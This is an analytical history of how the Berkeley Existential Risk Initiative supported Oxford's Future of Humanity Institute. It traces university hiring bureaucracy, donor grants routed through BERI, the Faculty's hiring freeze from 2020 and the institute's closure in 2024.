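# BERI's support for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2017–2022

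## Why an Oxford institute looked for help outside the university

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small American charity that gives university research groups services, staff and flexible funding. Between 2017 and 2022 it supported the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute inside Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Both organisations worked on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Faculty controlled FHI's appointments and accounts, and FHI's staff found that control slow and restrictive. BERI held its money and hired its people outside Oxford, so it could do some things for FHI that FHI could not easily do itself.

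The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and donor to Oxford, provided the first funding, which paid for a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), lists three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Anders Sandberg was one of them and stayed to the end. The group first studied the ethics of human enhancement, then moved towards global catastrophes and, from about 2010, the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). By autumn 2017, its quarterly update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) listed four areas of work: AI safety, AI strategy, biological risk and "macrostrategy", the study of which present choices matter most for humanity's long-run future. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI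 had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

Private money paid for much of that growth. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became FHI's largest funder. It made two major grants, of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history.

### From a grant to a person

FHI's researchers held university contracts, and its grants went into an account within the Faculty. Even when FHI had found a donor willing to pay a new employee's salary, several things still had to happen before it could hire them, and other people controlled most of those steps.

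The first was getting permission to apply. Oxford's faculties vet applications for outside money before a funder sees them. The Faculty of Asian and Middle Eastern Studies' rules show how this can work, though the Philosophy Faculty's may have differed. Under its *Research Grant Application Approval Process*, a research committee that meets once a term considers an outline and later a near-final draft, and it can withhold approval at the end. The committee can also handle applications by email between meetings, and it exempts grants of £5,000 or less that don't affect the faculty's finances or staffing. An applicant on a fixed-term contract must find a mentor with a permanent Oxford post. FHI hired its researchers on contracts of two or three years, so a similar rule would have applied to most of them.

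Oxford's Humanities Division sits above the faculties. According to the division's *Research Support*, its research support team works with a central office, Research Services, to help ensure that applications comply with the funder's terms and the University's policies.

A researcher cannot spend a grant as soon as the funder awards it. In the paediatrics department, according to the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, Research Services reviews any funding contract and the department's grants office checks the costing against the award. Research Services then creates a project code in the accounting system, and Research Accounts loads the budget onto it. The researcher learns that the account is live only after these steps. Another medical department warns, in the university's *Successful applications*, that negotiating a large and complex contract can take several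 months, although its grants team can usually open a temporary code so that spending can start earlier.

FHI's best-known complaint is about how hard it was to get access to a grant that had already been approved. One of its administrators invented a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that was the actual effort it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account within the Faculty after both the funder and the University had approved it. Sandberg names neither the funder nor the sum. He tells the story in a passage on FHI's final years but gives no date, so it may well have happened after BERI began helping.

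Once the account was open, the post itself needed approval. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) shows who decided what in April 2020, when the University restricted recruitment in all departments to contain salary costs. A department could still decide on ordinary research posts that outside money paid for. Senior research posts went to a central Senior Appointments Panel, which met monthly and already had its own guidelines for such cases. New professional and support posts went through the division to another central panel, even when a donor was paying, and contractors also needed a panel's approval. Some of these requirements were new that spring, so the protocol cannot be taken as a description of 2017, but its division of powers is still informative. A junior research post with outside funding could avoid central approval, but it still needed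 approval from the department, which in FHI's case was the Faculty.

The Faculty also influenced whom FHI could hire. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that in the early years some hires had to be people whose work such panels would understand. The final report's section on lessons learned describes senior appointments of people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty as "nearly impossible to arrange". This was a serious handicap for an institute that wanted computer scientists, biologists and political scientists as well as philosophers. The pressure to hire conventional academics, in practice people with postdoctoral posts at elite universities, also worked against minorities and in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

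University salary rules also limited what FHI could pay. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of FHI's former staff for a book. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) quotes Bostrom on a Yale Law School graduate who came as an unpaid intern to do office chores. When the intern became a junior administrator, the rules meant the job paid, in Bostrom's words, "next to nothing". A former member of the team also told Ough that FHI once lost a new hire because the Faculty was slow.

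Some of FHI's trouble in hiring came from its finances rather than Oxford's procedures. In early 2017 the institute took in and spent about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and it had about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. Open Philanthropy considered this too little. In *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), its page on the first of its two large grants, the foundation explained that with a reserve of slightly more than a year's spending, FHI could make job offers that did not depend on a pending grant application, or keep staff on between grants. FHI planned to put £1 million of the new money into reserves for this purpose.

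Money could solve that problem, but the 2018 grant suggests that it did much less for the other one. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg attributes this to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and then to the freeze it imposed on FHI's recruitment from 2020. The limited capacity is the relevant cause here, because even a willing faculty office has limited time for advertisements, panels and contracts, and FHI was trying to grow faster than a philosophy department normally does.

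These are FHI's own accounts, from people who had just lost their institute or had left it in frustration. The Faculty's version is almost entirely missing. When Ough sent the University detailed questions, it replied with the short general statement it had already issued on the closure. Bostrom explained the friction to Ough as a difference of culture, since the Faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person forty years later, whereas FHI wanted to change direction as its research did. Others put part of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that in his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and the University reproved FHI's staff for things like using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relations with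 the Faculty and several times misjudged how its messages would be received. So FHI probably caused some of the friction, but the panels, project codes and pay scales applied to everyone at Oxford, and FHI would have faced them even if it had been more cooperative.

### BERI's offer

Across the Atlantic, BERI's founders were responding to the same problem. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, created the charity, which was incorporated in February 2017. It received one of its first grants a month later from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of charitable donations, which gave it $14,838, all the money the fund then had. The fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout note explains that BERI would be independent of any university so that it could help several groups at once and move faster than a university allows.

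BERI's first client was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human values. In a 2017 funding proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI described two early jobs that show the kind of help it meant to provide. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff were not available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator. CHAI also needed someone to take over its website from a student, Smitha Milli. BERI lent the group a professional web developer, who usually dealt with requests the same day, while CHAI worked on hiring its own contractor through the university.

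A research group came to BERI with a need it had already identified. BERI's executive director, with outside advice, judged how much the work mattered and whether someone else would do it anyway. If BERI took the work on, it found a contractor or part-time employee and tried that person on small projects, typically for two months, before offering anything larger. BERI expected to try a few people before finding a good one, so it budgeted for several trials per role. The research group got the service without having to create a university post.

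FHI tested people by hiring them on contracts of two or three years, because dismissing anyone was, Sandberg writes, "basically impossible within the University". It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it hired. For support work, BERI's two-month trial made a hiring mistake much easier to correct, though the comparison is loose because FHI was mostly judging researchers and BERI was trying out web developers and event organisers.

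BERI also told Open Philanthropy that it had few restrictions on what it could fund. The possible services included machine-learning engineering, illustration, typesetting, booking travel, equipping desks, paying for workshops and sponsoring visiting researchers. A grant committee would count hardly any of this as research. Academics would otherwise do much of this work themselves, badly and at the expense of their research, or go without it.

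In 2017 most of this was still a plan. BERI had a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant, a few contractors and a volunteer executive director who wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. It had about $50,000 available, including pledges and a loan. It asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover a year and a half: $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. A further $245,810 would have paid for additional work, some of it perhaps with other research groups.

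In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, none of it for FHI. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), Open Philanthropy described the purpose as support for BERI's work with CHAI and for the core staff who oversaw that work. It also gave its impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support, and thought BERI could plausibly go on to help other universities as it had helped CHAI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of FHI, so it had some basis for an opinion, but it offered no figures.

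In the proposal, BERI said it expected to support several major AI safety organisations over the following year, "in particular" CHAI and FHI. It reported that FHI had expressed interest and that "a few small projects" with the institute were in development, but did not say what they were. In a footnote, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then FHI's Director of Research, said he was pleased to see the work with CHAI and hoped that, as BERI's capacity grew, "we at Oxford might benefit from working with BERI as well". His statement did not commit either side to a sum, a post or a date.

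In its update for the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that Kyle Scott, who had been central to its operations for several years, was leaving to move back to the United States and work at BERI. The charity thus gained someone who knew from experience how FHI got things done at Oxford.

Snyder-Beattie did not explain why FHI wanted BERI's help, but the Faculty's freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising cannot have been the reason, because it came about three years later. In 2017 FHI was still free to recruit, had just received the first of its two large grants from Open Philanthropy, and was about to begin the fastest growth in its history.

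## The money and the staff, 2017–2022

BERI's earliest dated help to FHI was with a lunch in December 2017. FHI held it for people interested in AI safety at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Long Beach, California. BERI was a Californian charity, so it could arrange the lunch much more easily than FHI could from Oxford. In its update for that quarter, FHI credited BERI with helping to organise the lunch but gave no sum.

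That same month, Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and now funds a good deal of work on existential risk. BERI's revenue for 2017 was $8,278,780, according to Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' tax filings.

Tallinn's gift was for grants, which BERI gave to other organisations to spend themselves. When BERI helped university groups, it kept the money and spent it on their behalf. The timeline lists nine grants between September 2017 and March 2018, worth $1,375,000. More than half of that was a single grant of $800,000 towards a permanent venue for the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian training organisation. None of the nine went to FHI or to Oxford University. The timeline stops in April 2018,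 but BERI continued to make grants. Intellispect, another site that republishes tax filings, reports 18 grants from 2018 onwards, totalling $5,923,837, but names the recipients only for 2022. BERI could therefore have made a direct grant to FHI in late 2018 or 2019.

BERI spent $7.3 million over those two years and took in only $2.5 million, so it was drawing on its money from 2017. By early 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to Tallinn and a few other donors, had taken over most of BERI's grantmaking. SFF could then give only to charities, so a project that was not a legal entity needed an established charity to receive its money. BERI was well placed to do this for university groups. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $150,000 grant to help BERI set up new collaborations, but did not tie the grant to FHI.

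BERI closed what was left of its own grants programme in 2022 and passed the remaining money to another organisation.

### SFF's recommendations for FHI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) announcements contain the only published sums that donors earmarked for FHI and sent, or meant to send, through BERI. They also include a grant for FHI that bypassed BERI. The table below shows the relevant lines from *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

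| Round | Donor | Purpose | Receiving charity | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | SFF | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | University of Oxford | $218,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | University of Oxford | $30,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-FHI Collaboration | BERI | $478,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Jed McCaleb | BERI-FHI Collaboration | BERI | $17,000 |
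| First half of 2021 | Jed McCaleb | GovAI at FHI | BERI | $17,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart's work with GovAI | BERI | $253,000 |

Donors gave BERI money to spend in support of FHI under the name "BERI-FHI Collaboration". Tallinn and the American cryptocurrency entrepreneur McCaleb were to give the collaboration $495,000 between them. That was more than SFF recommended in the same round for BERI's work with either of two similar groups, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ($347,000) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk ($37,000). It was still small compared with FHI's other income. At 2021 exchange rates it was about £360,000, less than 3% of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant.

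The last two lines of the table should be kept separate from that total. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as an FHI programme in late 2017 and left Oxford University in 2021. The $17,000 was for GovAI while it was still part of FHI. Trager and Barnhart were researchers working "in collaboration with GovAI", and their $253,000 was for their own work on AI governance, so it supported FHI only indirectly, if at all.

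In the 2020 round, SFF directed $248,000 to the University itself for the Research Scholars Programme, FHI's scheme for early-career researchers. Tallinn was also to give BERI $247,000 in that round for general support, with no mention of FHI. A few months later, SFF was directing money meant for FHI to BERI instead. The Faculty's freeze, which began in 2020, is the obvious explanation, though SFF gave no reason for either choice.

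To set grant amounts, SFF asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and they revise their estimates as they talk to one another. Each donor decides how much weight to give each recommender, and the donors can then adjust the calculated amounts. By design, this process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. The $495,000 is therefore weak evidence of what the six recommenders as a group thought of BERI's work for FHI, although any of them could have vetoed SFF's endorsement of the grant and none did.

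### Whether the money arrived

SFF warned that some of the grants on its list might not happen if the donors found them too difficult or slow to finalise, so a recommendation alone does not show that BERI received any money.

There is better evidence for Tallinn's share. In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted BERI $1,596,000, according to Grantable, a website that compiles grants from American tax filings. Founders Pledge listed six purposes for the money, including FHI and the work of Trager and Barnhart, but did not say how much went to each. Between the second half of 2020 and the second half of 2021, SFF recommended six grants from Tallinn to BERI that add up to exactly the same amount: $247,000, $478,000, $333,000, $253,000, $37,000 and $248,000.

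That would be a remarkable coincidence unless Founders Pledge was paying out Tallinn's grants in full, so BERI very probably received the whole $478,000. SFF had recommended the $247,000 for general support, whereas Founders Pledge lists it for a machine-learning research engineer programme, but this doesn't affect the line for FHI. There is no similar record of McCaleb's $17,000, so it is unclear whether BERI received it.

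The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists no further recommendation for the BERI-FHI Collaboration. That round included $591,000 from Tallinn for GovAI, through the Centre for Effective Altruism rather than BERI. Founders Pledge gave BERI another $318,000 in 2022 for its work with CHAI and one other group.

BERI may have received more for FHI than these figures show. It names donors only with their permission, as BERI's *Transparency* explains, and combines the other gifts into a single line for each year. Some of the largest gifts also have labels too vague to show whether they were for FHI. For example, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave BERI $5,165,300 in 2022 for "Public Safety".

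### What BERI spent

BERI spent money on FHI's behalf rather than simply forwarding it to Oxford. In its 2021 tax filing, republished by Siviq, BERI reported spending $1,834,579 on collaborations with university groups, including Oxford's. Grants made up $73,855 of that, about 4%, and the rest paid for people and goods. Across all of BERI's work, grants to recipients outside the United States totaled $3,000 that year.

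Most of the people BERI paid were contractors. It had 13 employees on its payroll in 2021, but it counted 77 people working for the collaborations programme in Europe alone, at a cost of $418,374. That averages about $5,400 per person, which suggests that most of the jobs were small or part-time. Across the whole organisation, BERI reported $1,072,313 in fees for services, a heading that usually covers contractors. It also spent $56,696 on information technology, $45,250 on honoraria, $44,331 on travel and $14,239 on conferences and meetings.

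FHI's share is unknown. The European figure covers other groups too, including Cambridge's, and BERI could have paid someone in America to work for FHI, so the institute's share could be above or below $418,374. BERI named the University rather than the institute in its filings, so the references to Oxford are ambiguous too.

BERI probably didn't spend all of Tallinn's money in the year it arrived. Its donor-restricted funds grew by $773,792 during 2021, to $1,900,588. Some of that may have been money for FHI that BERI carried over into 2022. BERI's foreign grants jumped to $298,299 in 2022. Intellispect's copy of that year's filing does not identify the recipients, so Oxford could be among them.

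### The jobs BERI filled

In *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, Sawyer Bernath, who had run the charity since 2020, invited research groups to apply for its free services. These included buying equipment, food and software, keeping an Uber account for researchers' travel, and hiring experts to support research. Bernath put the total value of BERI's support for university groups since 2017 at over $4 million. If BERI had spent the whole $495,000 for FHI by then, FHI's share would have been about an eighth.

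Two months later, in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (2022), Bernath wrote that everyone BERI had hired in the previous three years was "embedded at some particular research group" and had no part in running BERI. Bernath did not name the groups, and BERI had 22 collaborations by then.

Research assistants and operations staff would both fit this description, but neither Bernath's posts nor the republished filings for 2021 and 2022 give a name, job title or start date for anyone in such a role at FHI. BERI only had to list its best-paid people in the filings. They included machine-learning engineers and a policy analyst, but the filings don't show which group each of them worked for.

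This gap may be partly due to a decision BERI made at the start. In its 2017 proposal, BERI said it would keep a private record of the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and the hours its contractors worked. It intended to share this record in confidence with its funders but not to publish it. The funders may therefore have a fairly exact account of what FHI asked for and got, while everyone else has only totals.

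### From request to payment

Robert Trager is the best-documented case of BERI paying someone connected to FHI. In the first half of 2021, SFF considered an application for Trager and Barnhart's work and recommended that Tallinn give BERI $253,000 for it. Founders Pledge listed the same work among the purposes of its 2021 grant to BERI. BERI reported paying Trager $160,885 that year as a research contractor, more than it paid any other contractor.

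The link between the grant and the fee is inferred from the matching name, year and purpose, as BERI's filing does not connect the two. The fee was about 64% of the grant. Barnhart's absence from the filing is unsurprising because charities only have to list contractors who earned more than $100,000.

The donor supplied the money, BERI held the contract and made the payments, and Trager did the research. It is less clear who directed Trager's work, but presumably Trager and Barnhart did, since the grant was for research they were already pursuing with GovAI. The arrangement therefore differed from an ordinary support job, in which BERI would hire someone to do what a research group needed.

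No FHI request of that ordinary kind is on record from start to finish, but BERI's general practice, most of it set out in the 2017 proposal, gives a good idea of how one would have gone. Suppose a researcher at FHI needed a part-time assistant for a few months:

1. The researcher, or someone in FHI's operations team, would describe the job to BERI.
2. BERI's executive director would decide whether to take it on. With 14 or more collaborations to look after by 2022, BERI may have handled small requests more lightly, but that is a guess.
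3. BERI would find someone and sign the contract, usually for a trial period at first.
4. The researcher would direct the assistant's daily work. This is an inference from Bernath's remark that BERI embedded its hires in research groups.
5. BERI would pay the assistant, presumably from the money that donors had given for the BERI-FHI Collaboration.

A purchase would be simpler. FHI would ask for a laptop or a software licence, and BERI would buy it, again presumably with the collaboration's money.

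The attraction of the arrangement was that Oxford did not have to create a post, convene an appointment panel or open a project code. On its home page, BERI described its goal as helping groups do things that are "difficult or impossible through existing university administration channels". Tallinn's and McCaleb's grants also had very few restrictions, as SFF had recommended them for "general support" of the collaboration. BERI had told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that it meant to be "quite flexible" about moving money between roles within a collaboration's budget. If it kept to that, FHI could have asked for an assistant one month and a workshop the next without going back to the donors.

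### What the recipients said

In its 2017 proposal, BERI treated the satisfaction of the researchers it helped as a useful proxy for its success. In January 2022, it tried to measure this by sending an anonymous survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied.

BERI asked the researchers to estimate how the projects it had helped with would have gone without it. On average, they reported that 35% would probably not have happened at all, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. The remaining 11% or so would presumably have gone just as well.

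It also asked how often its involvement had made things worse. Only 23 people answered, of whom 22 said zero and one said 20%.

The comments were warm. One person, who could have been from FHI or any of the other groups, praised BERI for "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another doubted that they could have set up an organisation without BERI. The criticisms were mild: BERI's advice was good about 90% of the time, and one respondent wished its support could have continued after they changed organisations.

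There are good reasons to discount the percentages somewhat. The respondents were receiving free services and had an interest in their continuing. Anonymity reduced the pressure to be polite but did not remove that interest. BERI also deliberately favoured people it had helped recently when choosing whom to survey (47 of the 58 in 2021), and slightly more than half of those it asked never replied. If the people who found BERI less useful were also less likely to answer, the true figures would be lower. It is also hard to judge whether a project would have gone ahead without help, especially after the help has made it easy.

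The averages also give every respondent equal weight, regardless of how many projects each had in mind. BERI acknowledged that this assumes it worked on the same number of projects with each collaborator, which it did not.

BERI published no separate result for FHI, so the 35% cannot be applied to the institute's projects. FHI's own figure could plausibly have been higher, because by January 2022 the Faculty had halted FHI's hiring, while the other groups' universities, as far as is known, had not halted theirs. It could also have been lower if FHI mostly used BERI for small conveniences. The benefit that people reported most often in the survey was getting something done faster or with less effort, which is still relevant to FHI because its staff complained most about slowness.

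## The hiring freeze, the ways around it and FHI's closure, 2020–2024

In September 2020 FHI was still recruiting researchers at three levels of seniority for all its research groups, with applications due by 19 October, according to *AMA Markus Anderljung PM at GovAI FHI* (Anderljung, 2020), posted on an online forum. Within a few months, the Faculty had stopped FHI from hiring.

The exact date of the freeze is not public. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute wrote only that the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (*Asterisk* magazine, 2024), dates the halt in hiring to late 2020 and reports that it came as a shock to FHI. One researcher, who apparently received a job offer in late 2020 and started in October 2021, remembered the freeze beginning in 2021. The Research Scholars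 Programme tried to recruit new scholars in January 2021 and could not. These accounts are compatible if the Faculty stopped new recruitment around the end of 2020 but honoured some earlier offers.

The freeze applied to FHI in particular, and the pandemic doesn't explain it. Oxford's general restrictions of April 2020 were meant to save money, but FHI relied heavily on donors. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar research group in the same Faculty with some of the same donors, kept hiring after FHI had to stop. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze.

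### How FHI shrank

FHI's researchers had short contracts and the institute could rarely replace those who left, so it was bound to lose most of them fairly quickly, even if the Faculty dismissed no one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, also sent to FHI's staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated poorly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University. The letter later reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

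Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then FHI had only as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. Sandberg mentions in an appendix that FHI lost the ability to update its own website that year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The University suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Ough heard that the University refused to discuss the institute's future with FHI's staff, on the grounds that it was a matter for the director. In August the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his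 duties.

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Money that FHI could not use

FHI had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and left much of the 2018 grant unspent, so a lack of donors did not cause its closure.

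The terms of that grant support Sandberg's view that the limits on hiring were to blame. The Oxford Martin School (2018), an Oxford research centre that had funded FHI's first decade, announced it as a donation of "up to" £13.3 million. Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures committed £6 million at the start and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. More than half of the maximum was therefore meant for recruitment, and it was of little use to FHI while it could not hire. Sandberg does not say how much was left over, and some of it may never have reached Oxford.

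In April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant for the Research Scholars Programme, but the hiring freeze still prevented the programme from taking on new scholars.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had a similar experience with a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. During the first wave, he wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened. The University would have found the grant too difficult administratively to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on software engineers from outside Oxford.

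### Ways around the Faculty

BERI was set up to solve problems like Kulveit's. Open Philanthropy had recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine-learning engineers to work with CHAI at Berkeley. Kulveit similarly needed someone other than a university to employ engineers with a donor's money. Ough does not mention whether anyone asked BERI to do this.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's *Mission* (2021) listed FHI as one of the groups BERI worked with. SFF recommended $495,000 for their collaboration in 2021, which could have paid for many assistants, contractors and purchases.

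None of these could replace a university job. BERI could perhaps have kept paying a researcher whose Oxford contract was about to end, but FHI would have needed the Faculty's agreement to extend the contract or keep that person on Oxford's staff. BERI also could not decide for the Faculty which posts should exist, or give FHI permission to raise money through the University. It was thus most useful for work that supported researchers, but the freeze did most of its damage by reducing how many researchers FHI had.

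FHI's allies tried to create a more ambitious outside employer. In *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK*, they advertised for someone to run a British charity that would fund research on existential risk and support FHI. The chief executive would recruit contractors and staff and register the charity as a visa sponsor, so that it could employ people from abroad in Britain, which an American charity such as BERI was poorly placed to do. Applications were due by 28 September 2020, so the planning began before the freeze, or at least before FHI's last general recruitment round closed.

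The result was the Future of Humanity Foundation, whose five trustees all took office on 23 November 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees: Future of Humanity Foundation*. Bostrom was the chair, and the others included Singh and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the BERI-FHI Collaboration. The foundation seems to have done little for FHI's ordinary staff. The researcher who joined in October 2021 worked in FHI's offices for more than a year without hearing anything about it. The Commission has since listed the foundation's reporting as 695 days overdue.

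FHI evidently did not depend on BERI alone for outside support. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy also provided $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. By then FHI shared a building with the Centre, while BERI was in California. The sum was close to what SFF had recommended for BERI's work with FHI a few months earlier, and the purpose overlapped.

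GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, went much further and left the University in 2021, in Sandberg's words "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". It gave up its place in Oxford, but it could now appoint its own researchers and accept money without the Faculty's permission, neither of which BERI could arrange for a group that stayed. GovAI has since become one of the leading organisations in its field, though governments and the public became much more interested in AI soon after it left, which would have helped any group working on the subject.

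The rest of FHI considered leaving too. Its senior staff discussed becoming independent, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or keeping Bostrom in charge of research while a chief executive managed the institute. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about moving there. They were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the association with it, and none of the other plans worked out. Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Philosophy Faculty of sabotaging the move to Physics.

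FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

### Two explanations of the closure

FHI's side says the Faculty gradually stifled the institute, which Sandberg calls "suffocation". Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle FHI's work. Several told him relations had worsened after a new chair took over the Faculty in 2018. Bostrom described "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures" and said he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

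Oxford has said very little about the closure. In its public statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it had decided after such consideration to close FHI, and that it recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the University had given him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. He asked whether the 1996 email had played a part, and the University said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

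The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the original mailing list was discussing the email, so the email could not have caused it. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion of the closure, someone who had been consulted in a review of FHI's position in Oxford wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The same person doubted that the email had helped FHI win allies, and that doubt seems right. By 2023 FHI needed people in Oxford to speak up for it, and its director was suspended for seven months.

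Sandberg blames the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for some of the unspent money, and the University reportedly gave much the same reason for closing FHI. This is plausible, since by Ough's account the institute had become larger than the Faculty that housed it. But a lack of capacity is a poor explanation for a ban on fundraising, because donors were willing to pay for administration, which was the purpose of Open Philanthropy's $400,000. Perhaps Oxford thought that more money would only bring more grants, contracts and disputes for the same few people to handle.

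FHI was partly to blame. Sandberg admits that it neglected university politics and communicated badly, and he thinks it kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The Faculty's reported grievances were often small. For example, FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

The Global Priorities Institute's survival through these years is the best evidence that Oxford's procedures were not the only cause of FHI's trouble. It dealt with the same Faculty and used the same building, but it could still hire. Its research was also more conventional than FHI's. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A philosophy faculty might reasonably put up with more trouble from a group whose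 work it admired. It is therefore hard to tell how much FHI's bad manners were to blame and how much the Faculty's lack of interest in its work was. The University has not published its reasoning, which might settle the question.

### What BERI had to do with it

Neither Sandberg's final report nor Ough's history in *Asterisk* mentions BERI. Former staff who have argued online about who was responsible for the breakdown don't seem to have mentioned BERI either. No published source connects BERI with the Faculty's decisions to impose the freeze, let the contracts lapse or close FHI. The account below is therefore mostly inferred from dates and from what BERI did elsewhere.

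BERI's support could have been a symptom of an existing problem, and the dates make this more likely. FHI was interested in BERI's help in 2017, three years before the freeze, and had complained about slow hiring and payments even earlier. BERI and Open Philanthropy also saw the problem as common to universities rather than specific to Oxford.

FHI's use of BERI is good evidence that it found Oxford's administration slow, but only weak evidence that it had fallen out with the Faculty, at least before 2021, when donors began sending money for FHI to BERI rather than to the University. BERI was working with 14 university groups by January 2022. If working with BERI were a sign of a failing relationship with the university, several of the other groups should also have been close to closing, and there is no sign that they were.

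BERI may also have kept work going that would otherwise have stopped. BERI thinks so, as did most of the researchers who answered its 2022 survey, though none of their answers can be tied to FHI. The BERI-FHI Collaboration's money came just after the freeze began, when a contractor paid from outside would have been more valuable to FHI than before.

The effect cannot have been very large. By June 2022, roughly a year after SFF recommended the money, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. When Bostrom paid tribute to the people who had kept FHI running, he named members of its own administrative team, including Singh, and did not mention outside help. A research assistant from BERI could have saved a researcher several hours a week without affecting whether that researcher had a job the following year.

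BERI may have made things worse, either by irritating the Faculty or by letting FHI put off repairing the relationship. This is conjecture based on analogies, and no former member of staff, university official or donor has made the claim in public.

The appeal to the vice-chancellor suggests that Oxford disliked FHI's attempts to get around the Faculty. A faculty responsible for an institute might well object to people working there whom it neither appointed nor supervises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former senior member of staff who had called FHI uncooperative, has also complained that FHI praised its administrators for working extremely long hours when it should have been fixing the situation that made the hours necessary. Like those long hours, outside help could have made a bad arrangement bearable for a little longer.

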